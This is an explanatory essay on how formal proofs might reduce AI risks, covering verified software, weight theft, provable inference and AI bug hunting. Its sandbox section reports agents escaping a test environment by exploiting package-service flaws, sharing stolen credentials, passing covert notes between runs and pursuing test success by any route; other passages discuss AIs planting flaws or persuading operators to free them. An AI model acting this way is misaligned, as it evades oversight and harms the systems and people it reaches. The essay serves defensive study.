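Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto called the proof "exceedingly likely to be correct" but added that no human understands it yet, Enter.co reports. Alpöge admits he hasn't mastered large parts of it. According to Maier, a version in ordinary prose ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Alpöge decided not to publish it. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester said this length surprised him more than the claim did.

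The note only outlines the proof. The argument starts from Stepanov's method, which mathematicians had used to prove a similar statement about curves over finite number systems. That method relies on polynomials that are zero many times at the same point, an idea with no obvious counterpart for ordinary whole numbers. Alpöge credits Claude with finding a substitute. He expects people will be able to simplify the proof enormously, and he plans to write it up properly.

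James Maynard, a number theorist, stressed that proving a theorem isn't the same as explaining why it is true. Somebody still has to find the essential ideas in the 17 million lines. Sutherland called the result "a human triumph" in remarks quoted by Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026), and said he couldn't wait to study the details. Rubinstein has already published a draft that explains some of the methods.

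A proof can be useful before anyone understands it. Thousands of published results assume the Riemann hypothesis, and mathematicians can now drop that assumption. One consequence is already available in Lean, through an earlier formalisation. It is Robin's inequality, which states that for every whole number n above 5,040, the sum of its divisors is less than

e^γ · n · log log n

where γ is a constant of about 0.577. This combined result has passed a full *Comparator* run.

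The Clay Mathematics Institute still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved on 22 November, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). Under its rules, the institute considers paying the million-dollar prize only after a solution has appeared in a qualifying publication, at least two years have passed, and mathematicians around the world have accepted the solution.

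## Which risks from AI would verified software reduce?

A proof about software can prevent harm from AI only if the harm depends on a program breaking a rule that someone could have written down in advance. Many attacks on computers depend on this, as do some of the ways an AI agent could get out of a test environment. A proof would not prevent an AI from tricking an employee into handing over a password, because every program involved may work as specified.

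### Attacks on infrastructure

Attackers who want to shut down a hospital or a power grid often start with a flaw in its software, and AI makes such flaws easier to find and exploit. The essay *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* mentions a Chinese state-sponsored group that probably used Claude Code to run an espionage campaign.

The most useful property to prove, and one of the simplest, is that a program never reads or writes memory outside the areas allotted to it. According to the essay, mistakes of this kind account for 70% of all security vulnerabilities. Proofs can also rule out cryptographic mistakes, ways to bypass a login, and errors that appear only when two tasks run at the same time.

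Large programs are the main difficulty. From limited data, mostly on seL4, the essay infers that proof effort grows with the square of a program's length:

effort = P · (n / L)²

The estimated effort to verify n lines of code is P × (n/L)², where P is the effort that a reference project with L lines required. The seL4 team thought they could repeat their proof of about 10,000 lines in 8 person-years. With seL4 as the reference, the 40 million lines of Linux would take 8 × 4,000², or 128 million person-years. SQLite, a database with 156,000 lines that runs on most smartphones, would take about 1,900 person-years, or about 20 if AI made the work a hundred times faster.

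The formula may overestimate the effort for programs made of separate parts. If a program splits into ten equal parts with simple connections between them, each part takes a hundredth of the effort estimated for the whole program, so all ten together take a tenth. The essay also predicted that AI would speed up verification by a factor of only 3 to 10 over the next few years, unless somebody made a major effort. The xv6 project verified about 15 times as many lines per person-day as the seL4 team, though not all of the difference was due to AI. Since xv6 is smaller than seL4, the project doesn't test how effort grows with size.

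Organisations also have to adopt the verified code. Researchers spent ten years on miTLS, a verified implementation of the TLS protocol, but developers would have to rewrite their applications to use it, and most have stayed with the unverified OpenSSL. Banks and governments still run a lot of software in COBOL, an old language with many incompatible dialects. Researchers wrote a formal semantics for COBOL in the 1990s but said it covered only 40% of the language. Operators of critical infrastructure can be slow to install even urgent security patches, so some of the systems that most need protection may be among the last to adopt verified code.

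### Theft of model weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the owner's safeguards. The thief could be a government, a criminal, or an AI agent with access to the server.

Verified software could slow the copying of a model's weights off a server by limiting how much data the server sends out. Such a limit is much easier to specify than the ideal guarantee that nothing leaving the server reveals the weights, which is hard even to state because the model's ordinary replies depend on them. Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with about 400 billion parameters, takes up about 200 gigabytes at four bits per parameter. If a server could send out at most one gigabyte a day, copying the weights would take more than six months. The program that enforces the limit could be small enough to verify thoroughly, but the proof helps only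 if all outgoing data has to pass through that program. A busy service would also need a higher limit, which gives less protection.

Employees can still carry out a disk, and a thief can steal the whole machine. Special hardware offers some protection by keeping the weights encrypted everywhere except inside a protected virtual machine. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* presents such tools for securing model weights and users' data. Typically, the chip signs a statement of which software it is running, called an attestation, and a separate server releases the decryption key only if that software is on an approved list. The list could be limited to verified software. But Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next* that attestation requires trust in the chip maker's keys and firmware, and in the chip's resistance to side-channel attacks.

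### Agents leaving their test environment

Companies use sandboxes to test what their models can do. A sandbox is an isolated environment meant to keep an agent's actions from affecting anything outside. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from one and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could exploit security flaws, and had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. OpenAI's technical report describes several causes, and a proof could have helped with only some of them.

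The agents relied on software flaws at several points. Their sandboxes had no direct internet access, but the agents could get software packages from Artifactory, a commercial package service that OpenAI ran internally with a connection to the internet. Agents found previously unknown flaws that let them use this connection for other purposes, and another that gave them administrator rights. They also exploited flaws in how Hugging Face's servers processed uploaded data sets.

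All of these flaws broke rules that are easy to state. A package service should contact only approved sources and give administrator rights only to administrators, and a server should never run commands hidden in a data set. A proof that Artifactory contacts only approved sources would also have covered flaws nobody knew about. OpenAI blocked the flaws it had found on 5 and 6 July and resumed its tests on 7 July, but a day later agents reached the internet again through a different flaw.

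The agents could communicate with each other without exploiting a flaw. From May onwards, agents in separate runs left notes for each other in Artifactory, using a credential that OpenAI had deliberately given to many runs. After OpenAI removed the shared credential and rebuilt the service, the agents found another way to exchange messages there. A proof that Artifactory worked as designed wouldn't have prevented this, because the design didn't rule it out. But anyone who tried to prove that one run can't influence what another sees would have failed, and would probably have noticed the problem.

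Months earlier, *The Scalable Formal Oversight Research Program* had described more generally how tools that each look harmless can together give an agent an ability that nobody meant to grant, such as secret communication with other agents. Von Hippel lists a formal theory of such combinations as an open problem.

OpenAI wouldn't have had to verify the whole of Artifactory. A small program could stand between the sandboxes and the package service, with the specification that after any sequence of requests r₁, …, rₙ,

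reply(r₁, …, rₙ) = g(rₙ)

where g returns a file if it is on a fixed list and a refusal otherwise. Each reply then depends only on the latest request, so an agent can't leave a note for another agent to read. The formula doesn't cover response times, which might still carry a signal. The list would also have to include every package the tests need, and OpenAI says its controls had to balance security against usefulness.

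Such a program would have to be the only way out. On 9 July, two agents gained full control of the virtual machines around their sandboxes. One tried to reach the internet directly, but OpenAI's network controls stopped it, so it had to go through Artifactory. If Artifactory had also been secure, this agent would probably not have reached the internet.

Other causes had little to do with flaws in software:

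- **Credentials.** An agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public data set, and shared them with the others.
- **Permitted access.** In May, an agent in a training run that was allowed to use the web had already used an exposed Hugging Face credential to look for a missing file. Perfect isolation wouldn't have helped, because this run was not meant to be cut off from the internet.
- **Configuration.** Agents also took over an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud platform. Modal said its isolation had held, according to Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. The customer's test software had exposed an entry point that the original version of the test doesn't have.
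- **Human decisions.** On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to agents moving through the network by way of Artifactory. They decided not to stop the test, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports.

OpenAI concluded that the breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. The agents were trying to pass their test and looked for solutions anywhere they could. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board came from a group of 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Most of the agents already had the answer they needed, but wrongly believed that the grader would also check how they had obtained it. Better isolation could have contained these agents, but it would not have stopped them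 from looking for a way out.

### Hidden flaws in code written by AI

People increasingly run AI-written code that nobody has read closely. It may contain accidental bugs, and a model with goals of its own might add a flaw on purpose. Scalable formal oversight is meant to address both problems. Dodds and Miyazono named the approach, and von Hippel has set out a research programme for it. The AI system has to deliver its code with a proof that the code meets a specification. People read the specification, which is short, and a proof checker checks the proof, which can be extremely long. For Fermat's Last Theorem, people had to read one line and the definitions behind it, while Lean checked about 13 million lines.

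Suppose an AI system writes a login program. Let accept(u, p) mean that the program lets in user u with password p, and let stored(u) be the user's real password. A careless specification might be

stored(u) = p → accept(u, p)

This formula requires the program to let in everyone with the right password but doesn't require it to keep anyone else out, so a program with a secret master password would satisfy it. Replacing the arrow with ↔ fixes this, because the program may then accept only the right password. The reviewer doesn't have to search the code for a master password or know that such tricks exist. But the program could still send every password to a stranger unless another part of the specification restricts what it sends.

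Von Hippel sees two main advantages of formal verification over other safety methods. The check doesn't depend on which model wrote the code or whether that model is honest. And if people can express a safety requirement formally, the result is as reliable as the proof checker, whereas an AI judge may share the faults of the model it is judging. Miranda adds that people still have to understand the statement being proved, its definitions and its assumptions. He worries that researchers who work with AI become confident without understanding, and he considers a valid proof of a wrong statement "worse than no proof at all".

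Von Hippel is frank about the weaknesses. His research programme and his letter *Proofs, Not Prayers* include these:

- The code may be harmful in a way the specification doesn't mention, or in a way that nobody can specify. For example, it might display text that does psychological damage to its readers.
- The AI system may exploit a bug in the proof checker.
- Many tasks have nothing to do with writing code.
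- Writing specifications is hard even for experts, and he doubts that the approach can work without much better tools for it.
- Proofs cost money, so companies have to be persuaded to require them. With open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, the users have to be persuaded too.

A reader of the research programme also asked whether this work might make misaligned agents better programmers. Von Hippel replied that this concerned him, but he expected AI to become superhuman at software engineering soon anyway and wanted some means of control to exist by then.

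For agents that do more than write code, the letter suggests monitors that enforce precise rules about what an agent may access. People could verify a monitor once and use it with any model.

### Which model gave this answer?

After an outside evaluator tests a model and finds it safe, the company could serve the public a different model, or an attacker could alter the replies in transit, and neither the evaluator nor the customers would necessarily notice. On 2 November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype that produces a proof that a particular model gave a particular reply.

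FlashProve's proof is cryptographic, not formal. It is a file of numbers about a single run of a program, and someone who cheats still has a tiny chance of succeeding. A formal proof usually covers every possible run.

Random numbers make this possible. Language models spend most of their time multiplying matrices. Suppose a server claims the following result, in which the last entry should be 50:

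```
| 1  2 |   | 5  6 |   | 19  22 |
| 3  4 | × | 7  8 | = | 43  51 |
```

To check it without repeating the whole multiplication, we pick two random numbers r and s and multiply both sides by the column (r, s). On the left we get 19r + 22s and 43r + 50s, and on the right 19r + 22s and 43r + 51s. The second numbers differ by s, so we miss the mistake only if s is 0. If s is equally likely to be any of two billion numbers, the chance of that is one in two billion. For matrices with 5,000 rows and columns, the check takes about 75 million multiplications instead of 125 billion.

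Real systems are much more complicated because the server has to fix its claims before it learns the random numbers, show that it used the right weights, and keep those weights secret. With FlashProve, the provider first publishes a fingerprint of the weights. Anyone with the fingerprint, prompt, reply and proof can then run the check on an ordinary processor.

Published security proofs for cryptographic systems of this kind have sometimes turned out to be wrong, as Bailey and Miller (2024) note, and this is where formal verification comes in. FlashProve's developers proved three properties of their protocol in Lean:

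- Completeness: the verifier accepts the proof of an honest provider.
- Soundness: a false claim has only a negligible chance of passing.
- Zero knowledge: the proof doesn't reveal the weights.

They also wrote a verifier in Lean, and proved that it accepts only statements covered by the soundness theorem. It is slow, so people would normally use a faster one written in C++. The C++ verifier has no such guarantee, but it agreed with the Lean verifier on every test. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all match. The program that generates the proofs is also unverified. A bug in it shouldn't make a sound verifier accept a false claim, but it could leak the weights.

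FlashProve generates proofs at about 110 tokens per second on one H100, a processor commonly used for AI. A proof for 1,024 tokens is about 19 megabytes, and checking it takes 17 seconds on 24 processor threads. An earlier system, VerInf, needed 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens from the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). FlashProve still uses 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as ordinary software does to process the same text.

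A provider could reduce this overhead by proving only a random sample of its replies. Proving one reply in a thousand would add about 7% to 9% to the GPU time for processing text. If the provider used the wrong model for 1% of requests, 300 proofs would have about a 95% chance of exposing this, as long as the provider couldn't predict which replies it would have to prove.

However, FlashProve can't yet be used this way for a normal chatbot. It handles at most 1,024 tokens, and by default each proof checks only one token of the reply. It also proves statements about a version of the model that calculates with whole numbers and always picks the most likely next token, whereas commercial services usually calculate with rounded decimals and choose tokens partly at random. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports that the whole-number version picks a different token from the 16-bit model at 6.8% of positions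 in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. Even at the lower rate, a 50-token reply would match completely only about 3% of the time if mismatches were independent. Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* describes a test in which none of 192 ordinary replies matched completely. A mismatch is therefore no evidence that the provider has swapped the model, unless the provider serves the whole-number version to everyone.

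Rival systems make different compromises. Solberg's own system, Sable, proves entire replies, including the random choices, for texts of up to 16,384 tokens. Proving a 4,096-token request costs about 6 cents, but about 20,000 proofs would leak enough information to reveal a secret model's weights, so Sable suits only models whose weights are public. Song's FlashProve-Next is designed to work with ordinary commercial software by checking random parts of the calculation and allowing for rounding. At its default settings, a provider could get just under half of the calculation wrong every time and still pass.

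Anthropic suggests that regulators could use such proofs to enforce a rule that companies serve only approved models. Researchers at the *AViD Workshop 2026* also discussed proving how much computing power went into training a model. Neither kind of proof would show that a model is safe.

### The five risks compared

| Risk | What to prove | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on infrastructure | Programs stay within their own memory and let in only authorised users | Old systems that nobody replaces; stolen passwords |
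| Theft of model weights | All data leaves through one program, below a fixed limit | Dishonest employees; theft of machines; flaws in chips |
| Agents leaving a test environment | Agents receive only approved files and can't affect what other agents receive | Tests that need internet access; ignored alerts; signals through response times |
| Hidden flaws in AI-written code | The code does what the specification requires and nothing it forbids | Harm the specification doesn't mention; bugs in the proof checker |
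| Doubt about which model is running | The reply follows from the prompt and the published fingerprint (a cryptographic proof) | Whether the model is safe; replies from ordinary commercial software |

Verification looks most promising for the first and third risks, because the rules are simple and attackers have repeatedly exploited software that breaks them. A proof can block weight theft through software, but a determined government has other ways to steal the weights.

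### Harm without a software flaw

An AI system that can't break out of a sandbox may persuade somebody to let it out. Von Hippel warns that if people don't know how a superintelligent AI will escape, it will probably escape through them. If the AI convinces an operator to copy a file out of the sandbox, even verified software would carry out the command, because the operator is authorised to give it.

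A verified login program still lets in an attacker who has stolen a valid password. Verification can limit the damage, for example with a proof that a credential for one data set can't be used to change any others. But people have to choose those limits and stop leaving credentials in public places.

Hardware can leak secrets even if the software is correct. FlashProve may have this weakness, because the time it takes to generate a proof could reveal something about the weights. Anthropic acknowledges this risk but does not address it in the current version.

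Finally, people can use AI to do harm without breaking any technical rule. A proof won't stop a model from explaining how to make a chemical weapon, because the explanation is just text. Von Hippel also worries about companies that use AI to bet on house prices or military operations. Such bets could make the companies money while endangering everyone else, even if every program they used had been proved correct.

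## Is proving software correct better than finding and fixing its bugs?

For a small, widely shared program with a clear specification, a proof can rule out even flaws nobody has found, which bug hunting can't do. For most other software, finding and fixing bugs will remain the main defence for years. Owners can also rewrite a program in a safer language, or remove code that attackers could reach.

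| Defence | Result if it works | Cost | Scale so far | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI bug hunting and patching | The flaws found are gone, but others may remain | A few thousand dollars to find a serious flaw, plus people's time to check and fix it | Reports to 680 open-source projects | Hours or days to find a flaw, often months to fix it |
| Fuzzing | The flaws found are gone, but others may remain | Mostly computing, once somebody has written the tests | Routine for major open-source libraries | Runs continuously |
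| Rewriting in a memory-safe language | Very few memory errors, but logic bugs may remain | Translating, testing and switching | Few large programs | Years |
| Removing exposed code | Attackers can't use what is no longer there | Lost features | Any system whose owner knows what it needs | Minutes to weeks |
| Formal verification | No violation of the specification, within the model | From hundreds of dollars to years of expert work | Parts of 123 libraries and a few small systems | Half a day to years |

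When a fuzzer finds a flaw, it also produces an input that crashes the program, so developers rarely waste time on false alarms. But it can miss flaws that depend on unusual data, such as one that SC Media reports Claude found in CGIF, a library for GIF images. GIF saves space by replacing repeated sequences of pixels with codes. In an image with 256 colours, a pixel takes 8 bits but a code takes at least 9, so an image with few repeats gets larger when compressed. According to Anthropic, traditional fuzzing would not have found the steps needed to confirm this flaw.

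### Project Glasswing

AI models have become very good at finding software flaws. On CyberGym, an academic benchmark, they found under 20% of the flaws at the beginning of 2025 and over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws, so they could fix important software first.

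Anthropic has also scanned open-source software itself. A dashboard from Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for 2 November:

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates, meaning everything Claude suspected | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Fixed in the original project | 629 |

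Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports to maintainers without the outside check, so some of these may be false alarms. The confirmed flaws include duplicates and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix (Anthropic, *About this dashboard*, 2026).

The firms confirmed 94% of the candidates they reviewed, but the share of all candidates that are real may differ because the reviewed sample was probably not random. The security company Echo pointed this out in May, when there were 23,019 candidates, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026).

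The number of fixes is also disputed. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, along with more than 1,600 duplicates. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, and its count may miss fixes that the ledger doesn't yet show. Anthropic's guide to the dashboard doesn't explain why the counts differ. Even the higher count, 629, is only 12% of the reported flaws.

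Maintainers had made 97 fixes as of May, and have made about 100 a month since. At that rate, they would need almost four years to fix the 4,458 open reported flaws, even if nobody reported new ones. Some of these won't need a fix, but Anthropic has also confirmed other flaws that it hasn't yet had time to report.

### Why fixing is slower than finding

A maintainer who receives a bug report has to reproduce the problem, decide whether an attacker could exploit it, write a patch that doesn't break anything else, and release the patch. Then everyone who uses the software has to install the new version. AI can help write the patch, but whether an attacker could exploit the bug often depends on how people use the program, which the code may not show.

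AI often overestimates how serious a flaw is. For example, Mythos rated a flaw in Temporal Server, a program for running business processes, as critical. Temporal's maintainers gave it 2.3 out of 10, because an attacker would already need a privileged internal credential. In September, Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* compared Claude's and software maintainers' ratings of the same flaws. Claude had rated 91.5% of them high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%.

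Many open-source projects depend on volunteers or small teams, and some have asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. In October the company began offering projects a free scanner that sends them Claude's reports without human review, which saves Anthropic time but leaves the checking to maintainers. Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) reports that testers who examined 97 serious findings from an early version found only one invalid, though 11 duplicated known issues or other findings. By contrast, the maintainer of curl, a popular tool for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports, confirmed six as low-severity vulnerabilities and not yet assessed the other nine, according to VulnCheck.

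Organisations that control their own code can fix bugs much faster. Birchtree's *AI thinks different* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying the company has found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That is almost 30 times the number of open-source fixes on the dashboard, although an "issue" in Anthropic's count may be much smaller than a reported vulnerability.

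### Safer languages and less code

The Great Refactor, a 2025 proposal by Herbie Bradley and Girish Sastry, would use AI to translate 100 million lines of important open-source code into Rust by 2030. TRACTOR (Translating All C to Rust), a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, has a similar aim.

The translation is difficult because C leaves out information that Rust requires. Compare the first lines of a function that adds up a list of numbers:

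```
int sum(int *a, int n)        // C
fn sum(a: &[i32]) -> i32      // Rust
```

In C, `a` is only the place in memory where the list starts, and nothing guarantees that `n` is its length. If a caller passes too large an `n`, the function reads whatever comes after the list. Rust stores a list's length with the list, and a program that tries to read past the end stops with an error. So the translator has to work out that `n` was meant to be the length of `a`, which may require reading every piece of code that calls the function. It could avoid this by putting everything in "unsafe" blocks, but then the translation would gain little safety.

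About 70% of the 95 public vulnerability records (CVEs) listed on Anthropic's dashboard concern memory errors, the same share as for all vulnerabilities in the last section. Rust would have prevented most of these errors, or at least turned them into crashes. It wouldn't have helped with the flaw that let anyone become an administrator of the chat program Rocket.Chat without logging in, because a faithful translation into Rust would have copied the flaw.

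Rust also doesn't prevent every memory error. Claude found one in Firecracker, Amazon's software for running virtual machines, which is written in Rust. Even when a program stops cleanly instead of corrupting memory, the stop can be dangerous in a medical device. A proof can rule out such stops as well, and Rust code is easier to verify than C.

The easiest defence is often to remove code. One of the flaws on the dashboard is in a module of the nginx web server that lets users copy and move files over the web. A server without this module doesn't have the flaw, so its owner doesn't need to wait for a patch. But someone has to know that no user relies on the feature. Removing code also makes verification easier. By the rule of thumb in the last section, the effort of verifying a program grows with the square of its length, so a program half as long takes a quarter of the work.

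### Four ways to look for logic bugs

A logic bug makes a program break a rule about what it should do, usually without crashing. For instance, a database should return the same rows whether or not it uses an index to speed up the search. If it leaves out a row, only somebody who knows this rule will notice.

Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compares four ways of using an AI model to find such bugs:

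- In agentic code review, the model reads the code, forms guesses about what could be wrong, and tests them.
- In an informal correctness proof, it argues in ordinary language that the code obeys its rules, and looks for a bug where the argument fails.
- In LLM-assisted fuzzing, it helps to set up tests that try large numbers of inputs.
- In symbolic execution, a separate tool runs the program with symbols in place of numbers, and a solver looks for values that would break a rule.

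Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* describes a test on 21 bugs disclosed between 2016 and 2026: nine from the database SQLite, eight from an image library, and four from two compression libraries. Claude Mythos 5 received the code from before each fix and could submit up to 1,000 inputs per run, with three runs for each bug and method. A bug counted as found if one of the inputs produced different results in the old and repaired versions. In the informed trials, the researchers told the model which invariant (a rule the program should obey) the bug violated. In the blind trials, the model had to work out the invariant from the code.

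| Method | Bugs found, blind | Bugs found, informed |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic code review | 11 | 20 |
| Informal correctness proofs | 8 | 21 |
| Symbolic execution | 0 | 2 (the model noticed 13 while reading the code, but the tool confirmed only 2) |
| LLM-assisted fuzzing | 0 | 1 |

Telling the model the invariant raised the number of bugs its informal proofs caught from 8 to all 21, with no proof assistant to check the proofs. This suggests that writing down what a program should do is worth the effort even if nobody proves that the program does it. However, the experiment exaggerates the benefit, because the researchers gave the model exactly the rule that the program broke. A large program has hundreds of rules, and its developers don't know in advance which one to check.

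Memory may also explain some of the blind successes. The team asked nine models about the bugs without showing them any code. Claude Opus 5 and its successors recalled at least eight of the ten bugs disclosed by the end of 2024, but at most one of the 11 later ones. Nine of the 21 bugs were unknown to every model. In blind code review, Claude Mythos 5.2 found five of these nine and ten of the other 12. This gap is consistent with memory helping, but five of nine is still far better than the result for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which found none.

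Anthropic's researchers then looked for new bugs. Code review found a flaw in macOS that could give an ordinary user full control of the computer. Informal proofs exposed more than 100 bugs in the part of Linux that decides whether small programs may safely run inside the operating-system kernel. They also exposed several dozen problems in the Rust compiler. One of these let a program read freed memory even though all its code was "safe" Rust, so the compiler belongs in the trusted base of any plan to rewrite software in Rust.

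An informal proof that finds no gap is much weaker evidence than a machine-checked one. In the blind trials, informal proofs missed 13 bugs.

### Bugs found while attempting a proof

People who try to prove a program correct often find bugs long before they finish. Category Labs, which develops the Monad blockchain, gives several examples. To save time, the computers in Monad's network agree on the order of transactions before they carry them out. They therefore judge whether Alice can pay a transaction fee from a balance that is three blocks old. To make this safe, the system reserves up to 10 MON (Monad's currency) in each account for fees. Category Labs wanted to prove that

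every accepted transaction can pay its fee when the network carries it out.

In the first design, the network checked only that the sender of a transaction had not spent the reserve. Suppose Alice had 10 MON three blocks ago, and the network accepts a transaction from her with a fee of 1 MON. Before her transaction runs, Bob sends one that calls a program authorised to act for Alice, and this program gives away all her money. The network checks only Bob's balance, so it doesn't detect the problem. Alice then can't pay her fee, and the whole blockchain stops.

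Category Labs found the mistake in July 2025 while proving the statement by hand in Rocq, which took four person-weeks. In June 2026 it gave the same design document to Claude Opus 4.8 for review. The model missed this bug but found a subtler one.

The proof was about the design, and a bug in the C++ code later crashed a computer on the test network. Claude repeatedly failed to find the bug from the code and the design document. Category Labs then gave Claude a formal specification of the function and asked for a proof sketch, but the sketch it produced was bogus. When asked for a counterexample to the specification, Claude found the bug.

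Category Labs now writes the specification first, asks an AI agent for counterexamples, fixes the design, and attempts a proof only when the agent finds no more. It has seen agents spend days trying to prove a false statement, then find a counterexample as soon as someone asked for one.

The company is verifying its own product, is recruiting verification engineers, and admits that its samples are too small for firm conclusions. Its trials suggest that proof may lose some of its advantage in finding bugs. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 found one design bug only when it attempted a proof. By June, Opus 4.8 had found the same bug in an ordinary review.

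Other tools combine the two approaches. Imperial College London's *The Jagged Neurosymbolic Frontier* describes a method in which a model writes down its assumptions about a program and a fuzzer searches for inputs that violate them. iTnews' *AWS unveils new software bug finder* reports Amazon's claim that its Project C2, which uses mathematical logic to look for bugs, has found about 800 in 22 open-source projects, including some that language models miss. Amazon's announcement gives no figures to support the comparison with language models.

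Category Labs also mentions a way to estimate how many bugs such searches leave behind, borrowed from biologists who count frogs in a pond. If one search finds n₁ bugs, another finds n₂, and m of them are the same, the estimated total is

N = n₁ · n₂ / m

If the first search finds 40 bugs, the second finds 30, and 12 are found by both, the estimated total is 100 (40 × 30 / 12). The searches have found 58 different bugs, so about 42 remain. But two AI models are likely to find the same easy bugs, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low.

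### Who pays, and who switches?

Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* chooses projects by criteria taken from OSS-Fuzz, a free fuzzing service, including how exposed a project is to remote attacks and how many people and other projects depend on it. The same criteria make sense for verification, but the code should also be small, change rarely and have a clear purpose. File parsers, compression libraries and cryptography fit well. A web browser is exposed and important, but it is huge and changes constantly, so verifying some of its components makes more sense.

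Proving shared code correct can be worth the cost to its users as a group but not to any one of them. Suppose a proof for a compression library costs $200,000 and saves each of 1,000 companies $1,000 a year. Together they would recover the cost in less than three months, but a company that paid alone would need 200 years. Each would rather wait for another to pay, so foundations, governments and AI companies have to fund much of the work.

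They also have to fund the right part of it. In *Claude Mythos #2*, thezvi reports that Anthropic promised $100 million in free use of its model and $4 million in cash for Project Glasswing. Free use of a model helps to find flaws and draft patches, but volunteers need time to review those patches, and cash can pay for that time.

A proof helps only if people use the verified program. Most developers ignored miTLS, the verified network library from the last section, because they would have had to change their own applications. Verifying a library that people already use, as CryptoProver and the study of 123 libraries do, avoids this problem. The libraries' maintainers would still have to update the proofs whenever the code changes. A typical proof in that study has about 600,000 lines, according to RBC-Ukraine. A maintainer who can't keep up with bug reports can't update such a proof by hand,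 so somebody has to provide AI agents to do it.

Old equipment is even harder to update. One of the flaws on Anthropic's dashboard is in open62541, a library that industrial machines use to communicate. A factory gets the repaired version only when the manufacturer of its machines releases an update and the factory stops production to install it. Some owners never install updates and get new software only when they replace the machine. If their machines last 15 years and are replaced at a steady rate, only a third will have new software after five years.

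### Do attackers or defenders gain more?

A defender has to find every usable flaw, because an attacker needs only one. AI makes the search easier for both. A proof rules out a whole class of flaws, such as writes outside a file parser's memory, unless the trusted base contains a mistake. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) argues for proof on these grounds, saying that AI can now easily find and exploit bugs and that the standard defences no longer suffice.

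But an attacker can use a flaw on the day it is discovered. Anthropic took less than a day and spent under $2,000 to turn a known flaw in Linux into an exploit that gives full control of the computer. Defenders have to fix the flaw and then wait for users to install the fix. Publishing a patch can also help attackers, because they can compare the old and new code to see what was wrong.

The head start that Glasswing was meant to give defenders is also shrinking. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic on a test of 100 exploitation tasks. GLM-5.3, a model anyone can download, gained full control of the program in 4% of trials, compared with 6% for Mythos Preview. GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, never succeeded. Because another model may soon find the same flaws, Anthropic will cut the time it gives maintainers to fix serious ones from 90 days to 30 in January 2027. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic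 Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* reports that the company will agree on separate schedules for critical infrastructure and other software that is hard to update.

So far, attackers don't seem to have used many of the flaws that Claude found. VulnCheck attributes 442 published vulnerabilities to Anthropic and knows of attacks using only two of them. In *Bug Finding Considered Harmful?* (Keles, 2026), a testing researcher who filed more than 500 bug reports in a month wonders whether bugs that billions of users never ran into matter much. He may be right about ordinary reliability, but security is different because attackers deliberately search for inputs that no normal user would produce. VulnCheck's count of two is also a lower limit, since victims don't always notice an attack or find out which flaw it used.

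Attackers are therefore likely to benefit first, especially against equipment that people rarely update. Proofs can help defenders soonest in phones, browsers and cloud services, where a supplier can replace a component for millions of users within days. Disconnecting an old factory controller from the internet will protect it more than a proof would.

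## Can proofs make AI systems themselves safer?

Most of the proofs described so far concern ordinary software, including the software around an AI model. Some researchers want to prove that the model itself, or what it does in the world, is safe. This is feasible for very small neural networks and for dangers that a simple rule can prevent, but nobody knows how to do it for a frontier model. Others want AI to prove theorems for research on how to build safe agents. AI can now prove very hard theorems, but this research mostly lacks good definitions.

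### Proving what a neural network does

A trained neural network is a long calculation with fixed numbers, so people can in principle prove theorems about it, as they can about any program. A typical theorem limits the output for a whole range of inputs. Take this tiny network with two inputs, a and b, and one output, y:

```
u = max(0, a - b)
v = max(0, b - a)
y = u + v
```

Suppose a and b are sensor readings between 0.4 and 0.6, and y must never exceed 0.3. The quickest way to check this is to carry the limits through the network one line at a time. Since a − b is between −0.2 and 0.2, u and v are each at most 0.2, so y is at most 0.4. This limit is correct but too high to prove the claim, because it ignores that u and v can't both be positive.

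Splitting the proof into two cases gives a better limit: y never exceeds 0.2. If a is at least as large as b, then v is 0, so y equals u, which is at most 0.2. If a is smaller than b, then u is 0, so y equals v, which is also at most 0.2.

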